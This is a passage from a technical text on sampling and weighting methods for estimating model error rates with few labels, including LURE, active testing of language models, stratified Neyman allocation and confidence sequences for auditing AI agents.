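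The Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE) removes this imbalance by giving later terms more weight. It multiplies each aₘ by

cₘ = N(N − M) / [(N − m)(N − m + 1)]

These multipliers are fixed in advance and add up to M, so the estimate stays unbiased. Collecting everything that multiplies a given loss leads to the estimate (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with weights

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]

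The average weight is now 1 at every position. If every remaining output is equally likely to be chosen, each weight is exactly 1 and LURE equals the plain average.

In an example pool of three outputs, A is wrong and B and C are right, so the true error rate is 33.3%. People label two of the three, drawn one at a time. In each draw, A is twice as likely to be chosen as any other remaining output, so its chance of being chosen is 1/2 in the first draw and, if it is still there, 2/3 in the second.

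| When A is drawn | Probability | Plain average | Ordinary weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 41.7% |
| Second | 1/3 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Never | 1/6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 41.7% | 25% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

For example, if A is drawn first, its LURE weight is 1 + (1/2) × (2/3 − 1) = 5/6, and half of that is 41.7%. The plain average is too high and the ordinary weights give an estimate that is too low, while PURE and LURE are both correct on average. LURE varies less, with a standard deviation of 15 points compared with 19 for PURE.

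### Outputs that can never be chosen

LURE requires every unlabelled output to have some chance of selection in each draw, which is the positivity condition again. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate what happens without it. If the selection rule gives a set I of outputs no chance at all, the estimate averages

R − (1/N) Σ Lₙ, summing over the outputs n in I

so it falls short by exactly those outputs' contribution to the average loss. In the running example, I is the 9,000 confident outputs, which contain 180 errors. The shortfall is 180/10,000, or 1.8 percentage points, all of it confident errors. The estimate averages 3.0% instead of 4.8%.

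The shortfall also equals the share of outputs that can't be chosen times their error rate, here 90% × 2%, so it can't exceed that share. If a rule excluded only 100 of the 10,000 outputs, the estimate would be at most one percentage point too low, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a bias is sometimes tolerable. When 90% of outputs can't be chosen, the limit is 90 percentage points, which is too high to be useful.

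Uncertainty sampling usually labels the least certain output, so no other output can be chosen in that draw. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to randomise it. One is to mix in some uniform draws, like the defensive mixtures for YouTube. The other, called softmax, makes an output's probability of being chosen proportional to e^(βs), where s is its uncertainty score and β sets how strongly the score matters.

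Softmax probabilities are always positive, but they can be too small to matter. If two outputs' scores differ by 0.01 and β is 10, the higher-scoring one is about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn. If β is 10,000, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and the lower-scoring one will never be drawn in practice. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) point out in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* that Farquhar and colleagues set β to 10,000 in their linear regression experiment. Murray and colleagues used 10 in their own.

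### Does the bias make classifiers worse?

Sampling bias can affect both the trained classifier and the error rate that a developer reports. The evidence on these two effects differs, though criticism of active learning often treats them as one problem.

Reweighting the training data can clearly help simple models. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, the selected points over-represented unusual parts of the curve and pulled the line away from the best fit. With PURE or LURE weights, a few labels were enough to produce nearly the best possible line.

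Neural networks did not benefit from the weights. Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on a dataset of handwritten digits with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without making the estimate more variable, but networks trained with them were slightly less accurate than those trained without them. Results were similar or slightly worse with pictures of clothing, another type of network and a balanced set of digits.

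They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning selects difficult examples, which raises the training loss. Removing only the second bias leaves the first uncorrected. For the straight line, overfitting was negligible, so the correction only helped.

Murray and colleagues tested this explanation with depth uncertainty networks, which learn how many layers to use, starting from a prior that favors few. These networks overfit less than the others in the comparison, so correcting the sampling bias should have improved them. The correction made almost no difference on nine regression datasets. Murray and colleagues propose instead that the weights remove bias but add variance, and that these effects offset each other. They also argue that overfitting can't cancel the bias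 because it is a form of variance, which adds to the squared bias in the total error.

The test is less decisive than it sounds, because the paper describes the sampling bias as the larger of the two biases in its introduction but as the smaller where it compares the measurements. The variance explanation still fits both sets of results, since weights add little variance to a model as rigid as a straight line.

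Weights may also stop mattering during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on image classification and found that weights had a large effect early on, which faded as training continued. This is probably because a large network can eventually fit nearly every training example. Once the losses are close to zero, multiplying some of them by ten changes very little.

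Biased selection can even help a simple model. In Dasgupta and Hsu's experiment with digits, a logistic regression trained on uncertain examples appeared to do slightly better than one trained on all 10,000 images. They called this "fortunate sampling bias."

Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, argue that reweighting doesn't address the real problem, that each choice of example depends on the labels before it. They add a term to the training objective for the probability of those choices. In an illustration with 140 selected examples, this raised accuracy from 92% to 99.5%, the same as with all 700. On benchmark datasets, the average gain after the first 100 examples was 6% when people labelled one example at a time. These results suggest that ignoring how examples were selected lowers accuracy, even if reweighting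 is the wrong way to correct for it.

The best way to choose examples also depends on the stage of training. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi tracked several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026). Up to about 5,000 labels, choosing typical examples gave roughly 2% higher accuracy, because the network's uncertainty was still unreliable. Uncertainty sampling worked best much later. This supports starting with representative examples, as people would need to do to find the overlooked group. But the theory assumes that every region of the data eventually has a chance of selection, and this assumption fails in Dasgupta and Hsu's example.

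*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) proposes labelling the examples with the highest estimated calibration error first, and using uncertainty only to break ties. This could direct labels towards confident errors, but only if some already labelled examples resemble the overlooked group.

### The bias in the measured error rate

An unweighted error rate from selected examples is still wrong, whatever the effect on training. Murray and colleagues found that LURE weights made almost no difference when training a network. But when they measured the loss of a finished network of the same kind on selected test examples, the unweighted average was too high until they had labelled nearly the whole test set. The LURE estimate was right on average throughout.

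Developers rarely make the correction. Farquhar and colleagues found that only two of 15 widely cited papers on active learning with images mentioned the bias in the estimated loss, and neither corrected it. Nair and Foppa (2026) report in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* that researchers in that field have not yet systematically explored such corrections. They warn that a model can do well on the materials it selected and fail on unfamiliar chemistries.

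Even with LURE, developers can't use the same labels to train a classifier and to measure its error rate, because the proof that LURE is unbiased assumes that the classifier was chosen independently of those labels. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the final threshold makes no errors on its own training labels, so LURE's weighted average of those errors would be zero. To measure the threshold's error rate, developers need a separate sample that can include the overlooked group.

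Farquhar and colleagues conclude that using LURE to test a finished model has little downside and usually helps. But in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that with up to 500 labels on two sets of images, a random sample usually came closer to the true loss than LURE did. They attribute this to poor loss predictions by the model that guided the selection, which led to weights that made LURE's estimate more variable.

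In the running example, suppose an auditor labels 500 of the 10,000 outputs, and each draw has a 90% chance of coming from the uncertain group and a 10% chance of coming from the confident group. LURE is unbiased, but each error found in the confident group adds about 1.8 points to the estimated error rate. The standard error is also about 1.8 points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of 500. In 37% of such audits, the auditor finds no errors in the confident group and the estimate is only about 3%, much the same as if the confident outputs had been excluded.

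Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the variance by using a second model's predictions for the whole pool. The random audit in the basic calculation can be used in a similar way, to correct predictions made for every output. Their method subtracts the part of each loss that the second model predicts and applies LURE weights to the remainder. It usually did better than LURE and random sampling on the images and on four regression datasets. As with an AI judge, the method helps with confident errors only if the second model detects some of them.

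They also derive a confidence interval for LURE that is valid in large samples, a guarantee that an earlier resampling method lacked. The interval requires every remaining output to have at least some minimum probability of being selected. As in the YouTube examples, it will still be too narrow when the sample happens to contain no confident errors.

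## Testing language models with few labels: weights against strata

Developers still have to measure a finished model's error rate, and the labels for that also cost money. Active testing is meant to reduce the number of labels they need. A second, usually cheaper model, called the surrogate, predicts which outputs of the model under test (the target) are likely to be wrong. People label more of those outputs, and weights correct for the uneven selection.

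Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Active Testing* and tried it on image classifiers. They drew each example with a probability proportional to its predicted loss and applied the LURE weights from active learning. The method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

Their results also show why the surrogate should differ from the target. Selecting examples by one network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than uniform sampling. On another dataset, a network's uncertainty underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate for the first network because it made different mistakes.

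### Cheap surrogates for language models

Kossen and colleagues retrained some of their surrogates as labels came in, which takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues reduce the computation in three ways in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt (50 for most tasks) and then never update it. They use surrogates smaller than the target. They also show that the surrogate's uncertainty alone can guide the selection, in which case the target only has to answer the questions that people label.

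They tested this on four sentence-classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews, tone in financial news, hate speech, and whether a statement is subjective. The target models were the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. With the same two models as surrogates, the squared error of the estimated loss was typically 25% to 50% lower than with uniform sampling, and the median reduction was 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so uniform sampling would need about 47% more labels to match the median result. The smaller model worked well as a surrogate for the larger one.

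The gains disappeared when the surrogate was too weak. On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test, the smaller Llama model got 42% of the questions right. With it as the surrogate for testing the best version of the larger model, the squared error at 400 labels was 30% higher than with uniform sampling.

The worst failure was on film reviews, where the larger model served as its own surrogate. At 400 labels, the squared error was 3.4 times that of uniform sampling. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. They inspected 136 reviews for which the target had given the recorded label a probability below 5%, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Removing all 136 reviews solved the problem. But about 45 of them had correct labels, so the target had been confidently wrong about those reviews. The removal therefore made the estimate more precise partly by deleting the errors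 that an audit most needs to count.

### Why weights failed on written answers

Berrada and colleagues' tasks need only a one-word answer. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Zeli Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer in free text. They first adapted the earlier method by averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over every token, or piece of a word, in its answer. With 100 labels, this did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks.

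Uncertainty about tokens rises when the same answer can be phrased in several ways, so Liu and colleagues switched to semantic entropy, which measures only differences in meaning. The weighted estimate still did no better than uniform sampling, and they concluded that the weights themselves were the problem.

If the surrogate assigns high probability to a wrong answer from the target, people will rarely label that output, and when they do, its large weight can dominate the estimate.

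A minimum chance of selection limits this effect. Kossen and colleagues never let an output's chance fall below 20% of what uniform sampling would give it, and Berrada and colleagues use 10%. Liu and colleagues don't report a minimum for the weighted methods they tested. A minimum would matter a great deal for those methods, because semantic entropy is exactly zero for many questions, and people could never label those questions without one.

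### One confident error under each method

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions and people can label 100 of them. The surrogate has high confidence on 600 of the questions, and the target gets 12 of those wrong. The surrogate has low confidence on the other 400, and the target gets 120 of those wrong, so the target's true error rate is 13.2%.

The weighted method gives each of the 600 questions a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, which is the minimum set by Berrada and colleagues. The stratified method draws 48 questions at random from the 600 and 52 from the 400, a typical split under the rule that Liu and colleagues propose.

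| | Uniform | Weighted | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the 600 questions | about 60 | about 6 | 48 |
| Added to the estimate by each confident error found | 1 point | 10 points | 1.25 points |
| Added by each other error found | 1 point | 0.43 points | 0.77 points |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |

All three estimates average 13.2% over many audits. But in 89% of audits, the weighted sample contains no confident errors, and the weighted estimate averages about 12%. Finding one confident error raises that estimate to about 22%, while it raises the stratified estimate by only 1.25 points. The standard errors ignore the small correction for drawing without replacement.

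Reporting the median error can hide these jumps. In this example, the weighted method's mean squared error is about a third higher than that of uniform sampling, but its median squared error is about 40% lower, because the median is hardly affected by the one audit in nine that goes badly wrong. Kossen et al. and Berrada et al. report medians in their main results, whereas Liu et al. report means, which may explain part of their disagreement.

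The stratified method also uses weights, since each label represents 12.5 questions in one group and 7.7 in the other. Its advantage is that these weights are much closer together than the weighted method's weights of 100 and 4.3.

### Strata based on semantic entropy

Liu and colleagues' replacement works as follows:

1. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. Software groups the ten answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If seven answers agree, two give a second answer and one gives a third, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero.
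3. All questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The rest are split by entropy into four strata of equal size.
4. For each stratum h, the software calculates pₕ, the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.
5. A stratum with Nₕ questions receives labels in proportion to Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + δ), where δ is a constant, with a minimum of one label.
6. People label a random sample from each stratum, and the error rates are averaged with weights equal to the strata's shares of the pool.

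Step 5 approximates Neyman allocation, using the surrogate's agreement with itself in place of the unknown spread of the target's outcomes. In the zero-entropy stratum all ten answers agree, so pₕ is exactly 1 and the square root is zero. Without δ, this stratum would get a single label, even though any confident errors would be there.

Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.75. Since the square root can't exceed 0.5, the sum in brackets is always between 0.75 and 1.25, so apart from rounding, no question can have more than 1.67 times its weight under uniform sampling. With Berrada and colleagues' minimum, the limit is about ten times the uniform-sampling weight.

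Liu and colleagues tested the method by simulating 3,000 audits at each label budget on four benchmarks, using answer keys in place of reviewers. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The next table compares how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Questions | Labels, uniform | Labels, stratified | Saving |
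|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5 4B, 9B | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5 2B, 4B | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (with images) | Qwen 3 VL 2B, 4B | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the surrogate had to produce 120,320 answers to save 74 labels, so the method saves money only if a human label costs more than about 1,600 surrogate answers. That is plausible if the graders are experts and the surrogate is a small model.

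A further test on MMLU-Redux separates the effects of the strata and the allocation rule. With proportional allocation, the strata reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of its level under uniform sampling. Using the allocation rule instead reduced it to 83.7%, and ideal Neyman allocation, which requires the answer key, would have reduced it to 82.8%. With these strata, better allocation could therefore reduce the error very little further. The remaining differences are also within the noise, because ratios based on 3,000 simulated audits have a standard error of about three points. The rule can't actually beat the ideal allocation, but at 100 labels it appeared to do so by five points.

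The target model's stated confidence might work as well as a surrogate model. In Choi and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.5, using stated confidence cut the squared error by about 23% without a second model, though that audit used different models and questions.

### When weights do better

The weighted methods may have failed partly because they favoured doubtful outputs too strongly. Kossen and colleagues draw in proportion to the predicted loss, which for a right-or-wrong outcome is the predicted chance of an error. In the running example of 10,000 outputs, the uncertain group has a 30% error rate and the confident group 2%. Drawing in proportion to these rates would send 62.5% of the labels to the uncertain group. Leaving out the squared error rate, which is the same for every design, the variance per label is

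0.1² × 0.30/0.625 + 0.9² × 0.02/0.375 = 0.048

Uniform sampling gives the same figure, so the weighted method gains nothing even with perfect knowledge of each group's error rate. The square-root rule from YouTube's sampling reduces the figure to 0.033. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues select using a root-mean-square prediction of the loss, which is equivalent to the square-root rule when outcomes are either right or wrong.

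Gentler weights can work very well when errors are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares weights, strata and a combination of the two. The combined method gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size but favours high-risk examples within each stratum. The table shows how many randomly sampled labels one label was worth under each method.

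| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Weights | Strata | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 7.8 | 0.95 | 9.0 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 1.65 |

For the digits, the experiment sampled examples in proportion to the fourth root of the risk score, which makes the weights far less unequal than using the score itself would. The strata were the predicted digits, which are a poor guide to where the classifier's errors are, so the comparison is unfair to strata based on uncertainty. On the breast cancer data, a poorly matched score made weights alone slightly worse than random sampling, which shows the risk of relying only on weights. Combining weights and strata usually did best. On another set of digits with 80 labels, however, each label was as useful as 3.4 random labels with weights alone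 and 2.2 with the combination.

Weights also do well when there are good predictions for each question. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses the results of about 2,200 older models to predict whether a new model will answer each benchmark question correctly, then corrects the average prediction with weighted outcomes. It also mixes in 5% uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 20 times its uniform value. On MMLU-Pro, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with as few as one-fifth as many questions, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

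Most of that gain depends on having past results. On a benchmark without them, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many labels to match the method, and Wu and colleagues expect no gain when other useful information is also missing. A company that checks a deployed model's outputs rarely has thousands of earlier models' answers to the same requests.

For a first audit, strata with roughly proportional allocation seem the safer choice, because they limit the damage when the surrogate is wrong. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found this design consistently reliable for image classifiers, with gains ranging from modest to tenfold. Stronger weights make sense once random audits have shown that few errors get low risk scores.

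### What the benchmark tests leave out

These tests measure how precisely a method estimates the average over a whole pool, which is different from the hidden failure rate. In the 1,000-question example, the stratified method's 48 labels from the confident group are too few to measure that group's error rate well, as with GPT-5.5's most confident exam answers.

Very rare failures need a different approach. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, an audit of 70 labels under Liu and colleagues' rule will find at most 0.12 errors on average, because the rule can't make any question more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) repeatedly shifts the sampling towards areas where failures have appeared, and uses a defensive mixture to limit the weights. This works if failures cluster, but isolated confident errors would still be hard to find. *Prioritizing Repeated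 LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts for retesting instead of estimating the average, which may find more failures but doesn't show how many remain.

The pools were also fixed, whereas a deployed model receives new requests every day, and the surrogate would have to answer each one ten times. If the surrogate became less informative, the stratified estimate would stay unbiased, as with score drift at Pinterest, but it could save fewer labels without anyone noticing.

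Finally, the tests used answer keys in place of human judgement. Liu and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers because disagreement over how to grade open-ended ones would have obscured the estimate's own error. Choi and colleagues list reviewers' mistakes, shifting inputs and open-ended answers among the things their audits don't fully model. Reviewers' mistakes distort estimates more when the weights are very unequal. In the example, wrongly marking one confident answer as an error adds 10 points to the weighted estimate and 1.25 to the stratified one.

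## Opinion surveys and agent decisions: sampling when the uncertainty score is wrong

The weighted estimates for language models became erratic when the second model was confident about outputs that were wrong. The same problem arises in opinion surveys, where each answer costs money and a model can guess many answers from a person's age, education and party. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes predicting everyone's answer, asking mostly the people whose answers the model is unsure about, and using their replies to correct the predictions. The method also works for auditing a model's outputs, where the "answer" is whether an output is wrong.

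### Predicting every answer and correcting the total

In the basic calculation, a random audit corrected a faulty prediction, and every confident output had the same chance of being checked. Zrnic and Candès let that chance vary. Let yₖ be person k's true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let fₖ be the model's prediction. Pollsters ask each person independently with probability πₖ, and Iₖ is 1 if they ask and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of yes answers among N people is

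(1/N) Σ [fₖ + Iₖ(yₖ − fₖ)/πₖ]

This is augmented inverse-probability weighting. Because Iₖ/πₖ averages 1, the two fₖ terms cancel on average and leave yₖ. So the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as every πₖ is above zero and the model did not use person k's own answer to predict it.

For a fixed group of people, the variance is

(1/N²) Σ (yₖ − fₖ)² (1/πₖ − 1)

Zrnic and Candès also include a term for drawing the N people from a larger population, which no sampling rule can change. Bad predictions increase (yₖ − fₖ)², which makes the estimate less precise but still valid. Suppose pollsters ask a random tenth of 10,000 people. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A model that is wrong about every person doubles that to 3 points, but its estimate is still right on average.

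The variance is smallest when πₖ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, √E[(yₖ − fₖ)²]. Nobody knows these errors in advance, so the method uses an uncertainty score instead. For yes-or-no questions, the score is twice the probability the model assigns to the less likely answer, and πₖ is proportional to it.

### What a wrong score costs

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 10,000 people approves of a speech, and pollsters can survey about 1,000 of them. The model's estimated chance of being wrong is 1% for 8,000 people and 40% for the other 2,000. The table compares three sampling rules when those estimates are accurate and when the true error rate among the 8,000 is 5%.

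| Sampling rule | Chance of asking a "1%" person | Chance of asking a "40%" person | Standard error, scores accurate | Standard error, really 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 0.89 points | 1.04 points |
| Proportional to uncertainty | 1.1% | 45% | 0.89 points | 1.89 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 4.8% | 31% | 0.58 points | 0.98 points |

As in the tests of language models, sampling in proportion to the chance of an error doesn't improve on uniform sampling even when the scores are accurate, but the square-root rule does. When the scores are wrong, the proportional rule needs more than three times as many answers as uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

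Zrnic and Candès note that the estimate's variance can increase greatly when a prediction is wrong but its uncertainty score is near zero. They therefore mix in some uniform sampling, like the defensive mixtures used for YouTube. Where they have past data, they use it to choose the share of uniform sampling.

One test of the method used a Pew Research Center survey that asked Americans about the candidates' political messaging after the 2020 presidential election. A model trained on half the respondents predicted the answers of the rest. For the same precision, the method needed over 85% fewer answers about Joe Biden than a simple random sample without predictions, and over 70% fewer about Donald Trump. Most of that saving came from the predictions. The method needed only about 25% fewer answers for each candidate than a uniform sample that used the same predictions, and the tuned uniform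 share probably accounts for much of that smaller saving.

When the model was trained on only 10 people, choosing whom to ask by its uncertainty was worse than choosing uniformly at random. Retraining the model after every 100 answers fixed this. For Biden, uncertainty sampling with retraining needed about 40% fewer answers than without it, and about 30% fewer than uniform sampling. These figures imply that uncertainty sampling without retraining needed about a sixth more answers than uniform sampling.

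### A path between the two rules

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) studied this failure in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, again using the Pew survey. They measured each method by its effective sample size, the number of answers a uniform sample would need to be equally precise. With a model trained on little data, uncertainty sampling had an effective sample size below the number of people surveyed. Its intervals still contained the true approval rate about 90% of the time, as intended, but they were wide. The same thing happened when GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias and misinformation and its stated confidence determined which labels people checked.

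Their remedy is to choose a rule somewhere between uncertainty sampling and uniform sampling while keeping the expected number of labels fixed. A number ρ gives the position, with 0 for uncertainty sampling and 1 for uniform. The linear path averages the two rules, which is the mixture that Zrnic and Candès used. The geometric path makes the chance of selection proportional to

πₖ^(1−ρ)

Halfway along this path, the chance is proportional to the square root of the original chance. This is the rule in the last row of the table, which does best whether or not the scores are accurate. That may be why the geometric path beat the linear one in the Pew experiments.

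To choose ρ, pollsters first question some people in a burn-in period and use their answers to estimate the model's squared error êₖ² for everyone else. Picking the ρ that minimises Σ êₖ²/πₖ treats these estimates as correct, though they might be wrong. If the starting rule already samples in proportion to êₖ, this method always picks ρ = 0, because that rule is ideal when the estimates are correct.

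Li and colleagues therefore minimise the worst case. They suppose that the squared errors could differ from their estimates by any set of amounts whose combined size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most c. The worst such set turns the quantity to minimise into

Σ êₖ²/πₖ + c √(Σ 1/πₖ²)

The added term becomes very large if anyone's chance of selection is tiny, so a larger c moves the rule towards uniform sampling. Cross-validation sets c by testing each candidate value on held-out data.

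In a simulation with 7,000 cases and 1,400 labels, the estimated error was half the true error in one region and a quarter too high elsewhere. Uncertainty sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213, 13% below the 1,400 from uniform sampling. The robust rule had 1,491, only 6.5% above uniform sampling, so its main benefit was avoiding the 13% loss.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) instead fits a smooth curve that maps the uncertainty score to the chance of selection. In a comparison of rates of enlarged hearts in chest X-rays of older and younger patients, each label was worth up to nearly three labels from a simple random sample. The curve can correct a score that understates the risk for all confident cases, but it can't separate confident errors from correct cases with the same score.

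### What "never worse than uniform" guarantees

Li and colleagues describe their estimator as never worse than the one from uniform sampling. Their theorem covers only the variance in very large samples, and it requires the chosen ρ to approach the best one, which happens, for example, if the estimated errors approach the true ones. In their experiments with real data, the robust rule was essentially never worse, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for an audit of 100 or 500 labels. They also warn that a poorly chosen c can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

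A small burn-in sample can miss every confident error. In the running example of 10,000 outputs, a random burn-in of 100 has a 16% chance of containing none of the 180 confident errors. The estimated error for confident outputs may then be close to zero, and cross-validation on the same 100 labels can't detect the mistake. Giving every output a fixed minimum chance of selection protects against this without requiring any estimates.

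The guarantee also compares variances over many repeated audits. It doesn't ensure that the robust estimate will be closer to the truth in any one audit, or that the interval around it will be reliable.

### A shift that leaves no trace in the records

A score that was accurate last year can also become wrong without any visible change in the data. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, simulated this for a company whose customers let AI agents buy things for them. The company wants to know which of two product changes its customers would value more. It has an easily obtained prediction of the difference in value for every record, and audits reveal the true difference for a few.

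In the most severe case, the true difference moved from 0.0065 to −0.104, which reversed which choice was better. The records and the predicted difference of 0.0105 stayed the same. Gupta repeated the audit 1,000 times for each sampling rule, auditing an expected 100 of the 4,000 records each time. The intervals were the usual symmetric ones, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Sampling rule | Typical error (root mean square) | Intervals containing the true value |
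|---|---|---|
| By past errors | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| Uniform | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
| Robust, adapted from Li and colleagues | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Sampling by past errors would need about 32% more audits than uniform sampling to match its precision. The robust rule's small advantage over uniform sampling is within the simulation's noise. None of the rules was precise enough for a confident decision. Even with uniform sampling, a typical interval would extend about 0.113 either side of −0.104, so it would just include zero.

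Coverage fell even though the estimator is unbiased, probably because audits were allocated using past errors. Few audits would then go to records where the prediction had since become wrong, and some samples would contain hardly any of those records. The same problem made YouTube's intervals too narrow.

In the survey about the speech, suppose the model is wrong about 400 of the 8,000 "1%" people, all in the same direction. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty selects 4.5 of these 400 on average, and each counts as 88 people. In about 6% of surveys, it selects none or one, so the estimate is at most 88 errors and the interval ends at about 260, well short of 400. These surveys alone make the 95% interval miss more often than the 5% it allows. A uniform sample would include about 40 of the 400, so its interval is much more reliable.

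Gupta also tried Bernstein intervals, which use a bound that holds at any sample size. They contained the true value in every run but were often too wide to be informative.

### Auditing agents over time

A single audit can't detect a shift that happens after it ends, so companies may want to keep auditing. Ameur and colleagues design an ongoing audit for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a sequence of actions. A second model judges whether each run succeeded, and people check a random subset of runs.

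The judge's mistakes can depend on the kind of run. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% on the longest third. A correction that uses one average error rate can therefore be badly wrong for an agent that takes many steps. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, such a correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Augmented weighting with a random human audit had a bias below 0.3 points for every agent.

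The audit gives every run a chance of at least φ_min of a human check. It assigns the remaining checks by Neyman allocation, based on how much outcomes vary in a first wave of random checks.

This refinement helped little in the simulation. The variance under uniform auditing was only 7.7% higher than under the ideal allocation. Under the two-wave design, it was 7.6% higher than the ideal with 20,000 runs and 1.8% higher with 500,000. If the gains are usually this small, a company has little reason to risk missing confident errors by using a steeper rule.

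In continuous auditing, a 95% interval can mislead because it is designed for one look at the data. If an auditor recomputes it after every run and stops when the result looks decisive, it has many chances to miss the true success rate. Lawyers who repeat an elusion test until it passes have a similar problem. Ameur and colleagues followed 200 simulated audits for up to 3,000 runs each. The usual intervals contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits.

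They replace these intervals with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with at least 95% probability. One way to understand it is as a set of bets against each possible success rate θ:

1. For each run, compute the corrected outcome from the augmented formula and subtract θ. Call the result W.
2. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1 + λW after each run, where λ is a small number fixed in advance. A second bet uses 1 − λW, and the method averages the bets over several values of λ.
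3. Reject θ once the average reaches 20. The interval consists of the values that remain.

If θ is the true rate, W averages zero and the bets are fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however often the auditor looks and whenever the audit stops. The auditor may also change the chance of a human check during the audit, as long as each new rule uses only earlier results and keeps that chance above the floor. In the simulation, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of audits.

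The drawback is wider intervals, especially if the floor is low. W can be as large as 1/φ_min, so λ must be smaller than φ_min to keep the stake from going negative. With a floor of 1%, the bets are tiny and evidence accumulates slowly.

The guarantee also assumes that the success rate stays constant. It applies to one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. If the company updates the agent, or users start giving it harder tasks, the sequence no longer estimates a single rate. A company that wants to detect changes could start a new sequence at each update and compare the sequences.

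### Searching for confident errors

All of these methods estimate how many errors there are, but they find few confident errors. Some researchers have instead tried to find as many confident errors as possible. Google Research calls these errors "unknown unknowns" in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*.

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for serious errors by classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. They explain why random checks find so few of these errors. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is wrong about 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it passed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

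Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, since these were easy to find. The researchers then made finding offensive pages a separate task.

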